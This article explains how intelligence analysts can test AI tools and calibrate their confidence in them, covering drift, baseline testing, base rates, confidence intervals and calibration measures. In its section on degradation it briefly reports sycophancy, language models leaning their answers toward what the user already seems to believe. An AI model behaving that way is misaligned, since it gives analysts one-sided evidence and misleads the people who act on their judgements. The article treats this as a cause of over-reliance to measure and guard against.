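# Calibrating Analysts' Confidence in AI Outputs When the Model May Be Degraded or Wrong

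## What it means to be rightly confident in an AI output

An analyst is rightly confident in an artificial intelligence (AI) output when their confidence matches how often outputs of that kind prove true, and rises or falls as the tool gets better or worse. Intelligence analysts in government, the armed forces and the police use incomplete and often unreliable information to make judgements that other people act on. Much of that information now first passes through AI software that translates intercepted calls, identifies vehicles in satellite photographs or condenses hundreds of reports into a page. Some of what this software produces is wrong, usually without looking wrong.

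### Where AI enters an analyst's work

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to gather information they cannot reach themselves and to interpret it. AI adds another layer of delegation. The minister relied on the analyst to read the four hundred reports, but the analyst may now have relied on AI to read them.

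In Britain, all-source analysts combine agents' reports, intercepts, imagery and public information, add professional judgement, and tell ministers and officials what remains unknown. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how AI affects this work for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, a government assessment body, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They call intelligence AI-enriched if any of it was derived from machine learning or generative AI. AI can be used during collection, when an agency filters bulk material or identifies a speaker, or later, when analysts search, translate and summarise what the agencies send them. An analyst can therefore receive AI-enriched intelligence in an ordinary-looking report without having used an AI tool. In the foreword, the heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversees the government's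 assessments, wrote that AI was not new to either community.

The CIA has more ambitious plans. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would be built into the agency's analytic platforms, where they would help draft key judgements, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for a person to review. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Ellis expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves.

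Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and news outlets described this differently. Government Executive wrote only that AI had generated the report, which leaves open the possibility that an officer read and corrected the text. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Whether an officer checked the text matters a great deal to a reader deciding how far to believe such a report.

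The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has defended the pace. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach." There is a serious argument for his position. British standards require assessments to be comprehensive, and Hughes and colleagues point out that analysts who refuse AI may breach that requirement, because they will miss patterns in collections too large for people to read. Refusing a good tool also harms people, though those people are harder to count.

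### Likelihood, analytic confidence and the tool's reliability

Suppose an analyst uses a tool that labels industrial sites active or inactive from satellite images. Before relying on it, the analyst's unit ran a baseline test, a trial on past cases with known answers. The tool correctly labelled 90 of 100 images of active sites and 90 of 100 images of inactive sites. Today it labels a new site active. The analyst weighs the label against other reporting and writes that the site is likely active, with moderate confidence.

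That sentence involves three separate quantities. The likelihood is the assessed probability that the judgement is true, here 70%; services often express it in a standard phrase such as "likely". Analytic confidence is a rating, usually high, moderate or low, of how sound and stable the basis for the likelihood is. The tool's measured reliability is 90%, based on a test with 200 past images. The analyst cannot simply use that figure as the likelihood for this site, because there is other evidence to consider and because active sites may be much rarer in the real world than in the test.

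Each quantity can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a fresh image arrives, the tool labels it inactive, and the analyst cuts the likelihood to 40%. The quality of the evidence and the reliability of the tool have not changed. Suppose instead that new collection produces an agent's report of deliveries at the gate, and power records that point mildly the other way. The two roughly cancel, so the likelihood stays at 70%. But confidence rises to high, because the judgement now rests on several independent sources and the next report is less likely to overturn it.

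When the unit repeats its test in winter, it finds the tool right only 79% of the time. If the judgement about this site would change without the tool's label, the analyst has to reconsider both the likelihood and the confidence rating. Otherwise, both can stay as they are.

Intelligence services care about keeping these things apart largely because of Iraq. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons, which claimed that Iraq could deploy some weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. A committee under Lord Butler later reviewed the intelligence (Committee of Privy Counsellors, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). It found no evidence of deliberate distortion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), but concluded that officials had put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear".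 Some of the material came from untried agents, as RFE/RL (2004) reported, and the dossier's drafters left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence. In the terms used above, the dossier gave readers a likelihood close to certainty, but didn't rate the basis for it or indicate that some of the sources had no track record.

Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry similarly concluded in 2016 that officials had presented the threat from Iraqi weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". Practice had already changed after the Butler review. According to evidence in the inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, the front page of every assessment carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it. The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets common standards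 for analysts.

Compulsory caveats guard well against careless certainty but less well against pressure to sound certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) described how the findings in the US national intelligence estimate of October 2002 became "far more dramatic, specific and certain", and its doubt that weak analysis alone could explain so quick a shift seems fair.

### Calibration and discrimination

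Many AI tools attach a confidence figure to each output, and analysts attach their own. These figures can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. For example, about 70% of all the claims given 70% confidence should be true. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

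A tool can be well calibrated without giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers, and it can give them lower confidence while being poorly calibrated. For example, two versions of the site tool might each label 180 of the 200 test images correctly. Version A gives every label 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its figures are useless for deciding what to check, since an analyst with time to re-examine 20 images has no reason to choose one over another. Version B gives every correct label 99% and every wrong one 95%. Its average confidence is 98.6% and its accuracy is only 90%, so an analyst who took the figures literally would be badly overconfident. But that analyst could find all 20 errors by re-examining the images marked 95%.

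Real tools fall somewhere between A and B, and which failing matters more depends on the analyst's purpose. An analyst needs calibration to use the figure in a probability estimate, and discrimination to decide what to check when time is limited.

### Why more trust is not the aim

Trust also differs from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An analyst with twenty minutes left may rely on a summary they distrust, and another may trust a tool but not have time to start it.

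Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Appropriate trust matches what the machine can do, and they had in mind cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320, while operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. An organisation that has paid for a tool may naturally want its staff to trust the tool more, but more trust would have helped only the mill operators.

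Lee and See call this match "calibration", a word that elsewhere means agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. They add two requirements that matter for AI. Trust should have resolution, so that a large change in a tool's capability produces a large change in trust. It should also be specific to the function and the time. An analyst might reasonably trust an AI coworker to edit a draft but not to write its key judgement, or trust the site tool in July but not in January.

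Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Suppose a trusting analyst accepts the tool's labels for all 200 test images, ending with 180 correct answers and 20 cases of over-reliance. A suspicious colleague overrules 60 labels, which corrects 15 of the tool's 20 errors but rejects 45 correct labels, leaving 150 correct answers. A discerning analyst overrules only 20 labels, 15 of them wrong and 5 of them right, and finishes with 190 correct answers, 10 more than the tool alone.

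In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They argue that a questionnaire about trust would not identify analysts with this ability, nor would a count of how often people agreed with the tool. Measuring it requires a record of what the person decided, what the tool advised and what was true in each case.

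Large language models, the systems behind most current drafting and summarising tools, make that record harder to keep. Their output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). An analyst who accepts a summary with nine true statements and one false one has relied on it rightly nine times and wrongly once, so it makes sense to count each claim separately. The causes of misplaced reliance include automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

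### How a tool becomes degraded or uncertain

The 90% figure from the baseline test applies to one version of the tool, running on one system, with one mix of images. Degradation is any fall in reliability below that level, and it can have several causes.

The input often changes. Suppose 160 of the 200 test images were clear and 40 were hazy, and the tool was right on 156 of the clear ones and 24 of the hazy ones. If winter haze covers half of all new images, the same tool will be right about 79% of the time, even though its code hasn't changed. This is drift, a change over time in a tool's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. The second kind is worse here. For example, the people running a site may start working at night, so that an empty car park no longer means an idle plant. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that machine-learning models degraded over time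 in 91% of cases as new data moved away from the training data. That figure predates today's language models and is weak evidence of how fast they degrade, but it makes stable accuracy a poor default assumption.

Tools can also cause their own drift. Hughes and colleagues describe a loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next, the new data share the bias, and the model then assigns higher confidence to its predictions. If the site tool's labels determine where satellites take images, its mistakes will affect whether the agency collects the images that might reveal those mistakes.

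Somebody may replace or alter the model. A supplier can issue an update under the same product name, and an update that improves average performance can still make one narrow task worse. A model can also be replaced for reasons unrelated to performance. Government Executive reported that early in 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, an order that Anthropic challenged in court. Ellis said that the CIA wanted to spread its work across several suppliers. That protects the agency against losing one of them, but it also means testing more models, since a baseline result for one model does not carry over to the next.

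Sometimes the model is unchanged but the system serving it has a fault. The software around the model may shrink images, cut a long report off halfway, or search an index that stopped updating last month. The output can still read fluently and look complete, which makes the fault hard for an analyst to notice. Lee and See describe an older case in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after a fault in its automated navigation system, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground.

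Finally, a model may behave differently in different contexts even when it has no fault and hasn't been updated. Language models tend to agree with what the user already seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy, and Ibrahim and colleagues count it among the causes of over-reliance. An analyst who asks for the evidence that a site is active may get a more one-sided answer than a colleague who asks what the site is doing. A test that used only neutral questions would not measure how the model responds to the first analyst's question.

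All of this assumes that the model's normal accuracy on the task has been measured, and often it has not. For example, an analyst may paste a stack of reports into a general-purpose model and ask which ones conflict, when nobody has tested how well it does this. The model may be excellent at it, but a tool known to be right 79% of the time is easier to use well than one of unknown quality, because the analyst can allow for the errors. Lee and See describe a similar pattern in studies of industrial automation, where a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people went on using faulty equipment if they knew about the fault beforehand. Hughes and colleagues found that British decision-makers lacked a robust process for assuring AI systems, and recommended a formal accreditation programme. Until someone has tested the tool on the task, its output is much like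 a report from an untried agent, worth following up but too weak to support a judgement on its own.

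## Testing the tool on the analyst's own kind of work

A baseline test gives an AI tool a track record, which an untried agent lacks. A careless test can make a weak tool look strong, so an analyst who is given a figure such as "90% accurate" needs to know which cases produced it. Hughes and colleagues say that the body that writes an assessment is responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI used to produce it.

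A published benchmark score is a poor substitute for testing the tool on an intelligence unit's own material, because few benchmarks contain anything like it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a framework for organisations that want to build their own tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the standards body ANSI.

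### Choosing the cases

The unit should first write down what counts as a right answer. For example, "active" might mean that the site produced something in the 30 days around the image's date. Without this rule, people will settle doubtful cases after seeing the tool's answer, usually in its favour.

The unit should then draw the cases at random from its own recent files. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from ten governments, asks testers to reproduce the conditions of real use as far as is practical. For the site tool, the cases should match current work in satellites, regions, seasons, image quality and share of active sites. A random draw achieves this unless the caseload has changed, in which case the unit should draw more heavily from the kinds of case that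 have become common.

Hand-picking a balanced set of easy and hard cases works less well than it sounds, because people misjudge which cases will be hard for a model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) analysed the results of 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers rated each question and how hard it was for the models.

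Choosing only cases with known answers also skews the test. A site's status usually becomes known because somebody took a closer look, and people look more closely at sites that seem suspicious, so the files will contain too many confirmed active sites and too few quiet ones. It helps to draw the cases first, then look for the answers and count the cases where none turns up.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a related problem with questions about the future. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could be known by the time of the test, and a model that knows the test date can infer that answer. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. Under that rule,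 a tester in 2026 could ask "Did this plant restart in 2025?" but not "Will it restart before 2030?"

### Keeping out what the model may remember

Many tools now contain a language model trained on a large part of the internet. If a newspaper reported in 2024 that a plant had reopened, the model may recall the report when given the plant's name. Its score will then measure memory, which will not help with a site that nobody has written about yet.

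A model's published cutoff date is a weak guarantee that it has seen nothing later, because the date often describes only the first and largest stage of training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had a stated cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. Its developer could have added later material in the final stages of training, so an exam held in July 2025 may not have been new to it. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as the safe limit, provided that nobody has since updated the model's standing instructions.

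A search function can reintroduce the answers even when the model did not learn them in training. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the results still prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The search engine had used later knowledge to rank old pages. For a baseline test, the unit should disconnect live search or replace it with an archive frozen at the right date.

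Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't make a case it remembers safe to use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models on questions from a forecasting site. The models did better on questions resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to intelligence work. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem, since nearly all of it kept to the false date. Differences between the earlier and later questions may explain part of the remaining gap.

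Even a slight memory of what happened can make a model's forecasts look more accurate than they should. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models this memory as a pull towards the true outcome from the forecast the model would make without it. For example, if a model without memory would give 40% to an event that did happen, its squared error would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, a pull of size w removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. The distortion is therefore largest for events that surprised people at the time and then received heavy coverage. Famous intelligence failures are events of this kind, so they are bad test cases, even though they are tempting to use.

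Zhang and Stadie also reject the usual check, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, and four of the five still did better on the older of these questions. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and the effect on their scores looks the same as that of leaked answers.

A more direct check is to ask for the answer while withholding the evidence. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. They scored the answers by how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, where random guessing gives 0.5. A score above 0.5 doesn't prove memory, because a model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the years 2012 to 2024, after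 its training text ended. Its general expectations happened to line up with good and bad periods. However, six of the seven modern models beat a comparison system that had no access to the outcomes, which is good evidence of memory.

A unit can copy this design by giving the site tool's model a place name and a date without the image, then comparing its answers with those of a model released before the events. If no such model is available, a simple rule such as "same status as last year" gives a rough comparison.

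Secret files have an advantage here because their answers may never have appeared in public, but the advantage lasts only while the test stays private. The International Network advises testers to withhold questions or answers for this reason, and NIST now runs a programme that tests volunteered models on blind data in a sealed environment.

### Judging blind and keeping a record

The judges who decide the true answer should not see the tool's output first. Hughes and colleagues warn that people may give too much weight to an initial AI-derived finding, and a judge who has read "active" will look at a blurred loading bay with that word in mind. Ideally, two judges decide each case separately, using evidence the tool did not have, and a third resolves disagreements. When the output is a summary rather than a label, the judges also need marking rules and should not know which tool wrote the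 text.

Analysts will want to adjust the prompt to improve the tool's results. They should do this on a separate set of cases, because a prompt tuned on the test cases will fit the peculiarities of those cases and make the score too high. The International Network asks testers to document every such change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

The unit also needs to record exactly what it tested. *Version Drift*, from the AI newsletter tairc, lists what can change while a model's name stays the same: the model's weights, the standing instructions, the settings, the search index, and the script that scores the answers. The record should identify each of these, along with the prompt and the date, and include the raw outputs. McMahon (2024) argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that American analysts must be able to recreate an AI tool's findings to meet their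 existing standards. They can't do that without knowing which version produced the findings.

Some tools give different answers to the same question on different days. NIST found that models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to any single question were much more consistent on one set than on the other. The unit could find out whether its tool's answers vary by running a few dozen cases several times each.

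### What the counts mean

Suppose the unit now tests its site tool this way. The earlier 90% figure came from a set with equal numbers of active and inactive sites, unlike the unit's real work. This time the unit draws 200 past sites from its own files, and 60 of them turn out to have been active.

| | Site was active | Site was inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged it as active | 48 | 28 | 76 |
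| Tool did not flag it | 12 | 112 | 124 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The tool caught 48 of the 60 active sites, a recall of 80%. It wrongly flagged 28 of the 140 inactive sites, or 20%. Of its 76 flags, 48 were right, a precision of 63%. It was right about 160 of the 200 sites, an overall accuracy of 80%. Overall accuracy is the least useful of the four figures, since a tool that called every site inactive would have scored 70%.

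An analyst needs the hit rate to judge a flagged site. Judging what the tool has missed requires both the recall and the share of unflagged sites that were active, which was 12 of 124, or about 10%.

Most tools let users trade precision against recall by changing the threshold, which is the confidence above which the tool raises a flag. Hughes and colleagues say analysts should expect to see both measures at different thresholds. In this test the tool gave 90% confidence to 40 of its flags, and 28 of those were right. If it had raised only those flags, precision would have risen to 70%, but recall would have fallen to 28 of 60, or 47%. A unit searching for a hidden plant would probably keep the lower threshold and accept the false alarms. A unit that wants to cite flags in its assessments would do better with the higher one.

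### Why the hit rate depends on how common active sites are

The 63% holds only where about 30% of sites are active, as in the test. Suppose the unit uses the same tool, with the same error rates, on 1,000 sites in a quiet region where 5% are active. The tool catches 40 of the 50 active sites and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 inactive ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags are right, or about 17%.

The share of active sites before anyone consults the tool is the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the rate of false flags, then

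hit rate = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

The calculation is easier with odds. The tool flags 80% of active sites and 20% of inactive ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a site is active by 80/20, or four. In the quiet region, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, a 17% chance that the site is active. In the test, they rose from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, a 63% chance. If a supplier had tested the same tool on equal numbers of active and inactive sites, the odds would have risen from even to 4 to 1, and the supplier could have advertised a hit rate of 80%.

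So a unit that uses the tool in a new setting should carry over the recall and the false-flag rate, but not the hit rate. Even those two rates can change, because inactive sites in the quiet region may be abandoned and look nothing like a working plant, and the tool might then raise fewer false flags. The analyst also needs an estimate of the new base rate, which may be little better than a guess, but a range is enough. If between 3% and 10% of the sites are active, between 11% and 31% of the flags will be right, so even at the high end a flag is a reason to look again rather than a finding.

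### How much a small test can establish

With only 76 flags, luck could have moved the 63% up or down by several points. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the unit repeated the test many times on fresh cases and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true hit rate.

The textbook interval takes the observed rate and adds a margin on each side based on the normal, bell-shaped curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that this method's intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a tool gets every case right, the method gives an interval of zero width, as if the tool could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian method or the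 interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

Wilson's method asks which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising. For an observed rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 48/76 and n = 76, this gives about 52% to 73%. An analyst can therefore say that most flags are probably right in a caseload like the one tested, but not whether the share is just over half or nearly three-quarters. The interval for recall, which rests on only 60 active sites, is 68% to 88%.

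The choice of interval method matters more for smaller samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The textbook interval runs from 76% to 99.6%, while Wilson's runs from 72% to 95.5%. In a test of a ship-tracking model, *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) reported a perfect score for spotting anomalies, but on only seven cases. The Wilson interval for seven out of seven is 65% to 100%, so a tool that misses a third of anomalies could have earned that score. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases, which seems a sensible minimum.

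Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. To know the hit rate to within about 5 points either way, the unit would need about 300 flags, which would take about 800 past sites. The cases must also be independent. If the 200 images had shown only 40 different sites, five times each, the tool would have tended to get all five images of a site right or all five wrong, and the true uncertainty would be much larger than the formula gives.

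### Checking the tool's confidence figures

Analysts can use the baseline test to check a model's confidence figures, however the model produces them. The site tool assigned 90% confidence to 40 of its flags and 60% to the other 36.

| Stated confidence | Flags | Right | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 36 | 20 | 56% | 4 points |

This is a calibration table. When the tool stated 90% confidence, it was right 28 times out of 40, or 70%. The Wilson interval for that rate is 55% to 82%, which excludes 90%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. When the tool stated 60%, it was right 20 times out of 36. The interval for that rate is 40% to 70%, which is consistent with the stated 60%.

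Expected calibration error condenses the table into one number. It is the average gap between stated confidence and hit rate, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |stated confidenceₖ − hit rateₖ|.

Here nₖ is the number of flags in group k and N is the total. The result is (40/76 × 0.20) + (36/76 × 0.044), or about 0.13. On a test this small, even a perfectly calibrated tool would have scored about 0.05 by chance, so differences of a few hundredths between tools mean little.

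A low calibration error doesn't make a tool useful, since giving every flag a confidence of 63% would have brought the error on this test to zero. Paleka and colleagues also warn that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. Suppose a tool gives 95% to sites of which 85% are active, and 5% to sites of which 15% are active. Its calibration error is 0.10, but most analysts would prefer it to a tool that gives every site the correct average.

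The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better, and giving every flag 50% confidence scores 0.25. A correct flag at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a correct flag adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the 76 flags is 18.96, and dividing by 76 gives a Brier score of about 0.249.

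That score barely beats 0.25, and it is worse than the 0.233 the analyst would have scored by ignoring the tool's figures and giving every flag the overall hit rate of 63%. The figures did contain some information, because the flags marked 90% were right more often than those marked 60%. If the analyst reads 90% as 70% and 60% as 56%, the score improves to 0.227. The overstatement therefore worsened the score by 0.022, while sorting the flags into two groups improved it by only 0.005. Even this gain may be luck, given the wide intervals for the two groups, so the unit should confirm the corrected figures on new cases before using them.

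Brier scores from different caseloads are not comparable. In the quiet region, where 5% of sites are active, an analyst who assigned every site a 5% probability without looking at any images would score 0.048. A supplier's Brier score is informative only when compared with the score from assigning the base rate to every case in the same set.

### When the field differs from the test

NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An analyst wants the second, which is less certain because the test contains only a sample of that population. A Wilson interval accounts for this sampling error, but not for new cases from a different population.

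In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 13 December 2021). The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, and it performed well. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Simpson.

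The 90% in this story was the program's own confidence, though people sometimes retell it as a tested accuracy that fell to 25%. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and blamed the training data. The confidence figure did not show that the program was working on unfamiliar data. If the program attached 90% to every answer, its Brier score on the new data was about 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by giving every answer 50%.

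The evidence is thin because it comes from one official's 2021 summary of an experimental program, with a rounded figure, no image count and no published study. Newer vision models may also handle a change of angle better. But the failure is easy to understand, and an ordinary baseline test would have caught it if the test set had included near-vertical images.

The site unit should list the ways next month's images might differ from the test set and break down the results by those differences. Suppose 12 of the 200 sites came from a new satellite and the tool was right on 10 of them. That is 83%, but with only 12 cases the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 95%. This is too few cases to show how well the tool works on that satellite's images, so the unit should collect more of them before relying on the labels. The unit will also have to repeat the test while the tool is in use, because even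 a good baseline becomes outdated.

### When the true answers come late or never

Many intelligence questions take years to resolve, so it is best to start recording the tool's answers now. Paleka and colleagues describe the gold standard as asking a system questions before anyone knows the outcome, waiting, and then scoring its answers. This also ensures that the system cannot have memorized the outcome. The unit saves each output with its date, the tool's confidence and the rule for deciding whether it was right, and nobody alters the entry afterwards.

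Scoring the answers as they arrive can give a misleading hit rate, because some kinds of answer arrive sooner than others. One clear photograph of loaded trucks can prove that a site is active, while proving that it is inactive may take months of watching. Suppose the tool raises 76 new flags, and after six months the unit has confirmed 30 as right and 6 as wrong, with 40 still open. The apparent hit rate is 30 out of 36, or 83%. The true rate could be anywhere from 39%, if every open case turns out wrong, to 92%, if every one turns out right. The tool's old rate of 63% lies inside that range. Until more answers arrive, the unit can accurately report only the range and the number of open cases.

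The unit can narrow the range by choosing some of the open cases at random and getting a firm answer on each from a dedicated satellite pass or an agent's visit. The choice has to be random because analysts left to themselves will pick the interesting cases. The sample should include some sites that the tool did not flag, or the unit will learn nothing about what the tool misses.

Summaries can be checked against their source documents, but checking thousands of claims by hand takes too long, so many developers now ask a second AI model to do the marking. Arawjo found that conclusions drawn directly from such marks are unreliable even when the AI judge agrees closely with people. For many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's bias by estimating it from a small sample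 marked by people and then subtracting it. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 500 claims. Analysts mark a random 50 of them and pass 35 (70%), while the judge passed 41 (82%). The judge's pass rate was 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected figure for all 500 claims is about 68%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 claims marked by people, and any errors in their marking will affect the correction.

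Analysts may never learn the answers to some questions, such as what a foreign minister privately intended in a given week. A panel of experts can judge such cases without seeing the tool's output, but comparing the tool's answers with theirs measures agreement with experts, who may share the tool's mistakes. It is often better to test the parts of the task that do have answers. If the tool concludes from forty intercepts that the minister meant to delay a treaty, the unit cannot score that conclusion, but it can check whether the tool quoted the intercepts correctly, attributed them to the right people and found the ones that suggested otherwise.

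The unit can also create its own tests with known answers. To test how well a model finds conflicts between reports, an analyst might plant 30 contradictions in a stack of old ones and count how many the model finds. Planted contradictions are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on how well the model would do with real ones. If the model finds only 18 of the 30, that is reason enough not to rely on it to rule out conflicts in real reports.

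## Reading the model's own signals of confidence

A baseline test measures how often a tool is right, but an analyst usually has a single output to judge. Many tools attach a signal that might help, such as a percentage beside a label or a chatbot's remark that it is fairly confident. Tools produce these signals in different ways, and some signals aren't available through an ordinary user account.

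Researchers often measure a signal's discrimination by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect sorting scores 1 and random sorting scores 0.5. In the baseline test, the site tool gave 90% confidence to 28 of its 48 right flags and 12 of its 28 wrong ones, and 60% to the rest. Its AUROC was 0.58, so its confidence barely separated right flags from wrong ones.

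### A classifier's score

In its simplest form the site tool is a classifier, a model that chooses between fixed labels. It computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels.

If the raw scores are 2.2 for "active" and 0 for "inactive", the tool reports 90% for "active", because e^2.2 is about 9, e^0 is 1, and 9 / (9 + 1) is 90%. The percentage measures how far one label outscored the other. An analyst can use it whenever the software displays it, but it means little when neither label fits. A photograph of a reservoir still gets two percentages that add up to 100, and one of them may be very high.

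Temperature scaling is the usual fix for confidence scores that are too high. It divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the conversion to percentages. A T above 1 pulls the percentages closer together, and the unit picks the T that best fits cases with known answers. For the site tool, a T of 2.5 turns 90% into 71% and 60% into 54%, close to the 70% and 56% that the test found. With only two labels, the unit can skip the raw scores and raise the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become about 2.4 to 1, or 71%.

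Temperature scaling needs few test cases because it fits only one number. But with two labels it never changes how the flags rank, so the site tool's AUROC would stay at 0.58. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists other recalibration methods, including histogram binning, which replaces each stated confidence with the hit rate measured at similar confidence levels.

### A language model's word probabilities

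A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its answer gives a confidence score. To get this score, the analyst's unit must either run the model on its own computers or buy access from a supplier that provides the probabilities.

Suppliers don't always provide usable word probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, planned to compare these probabilities with stated confidence across 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They compared them for only three, partly because they couldn't get usable probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or the DeepSeek models.

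The same study ran into a second problem. Once a model's written reasoning reaches "therefore the answer should be: C", the model will almost certainly answer C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability of the final answer then mostly measures whether the model copied its own conclusion.

Even without written reasoning, word probabilities measure how expected the wording is, which is only loosely related to its truth. A model may split probability between "the plant is running" and "the site is active" although they mean the same thing. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples, can also change the scores for unrelated reasons. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that it often changed a model's confidence in an output when the quality of the output had not changed. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own reports should therefore discard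 its old confidence thresholds and measure new ones.

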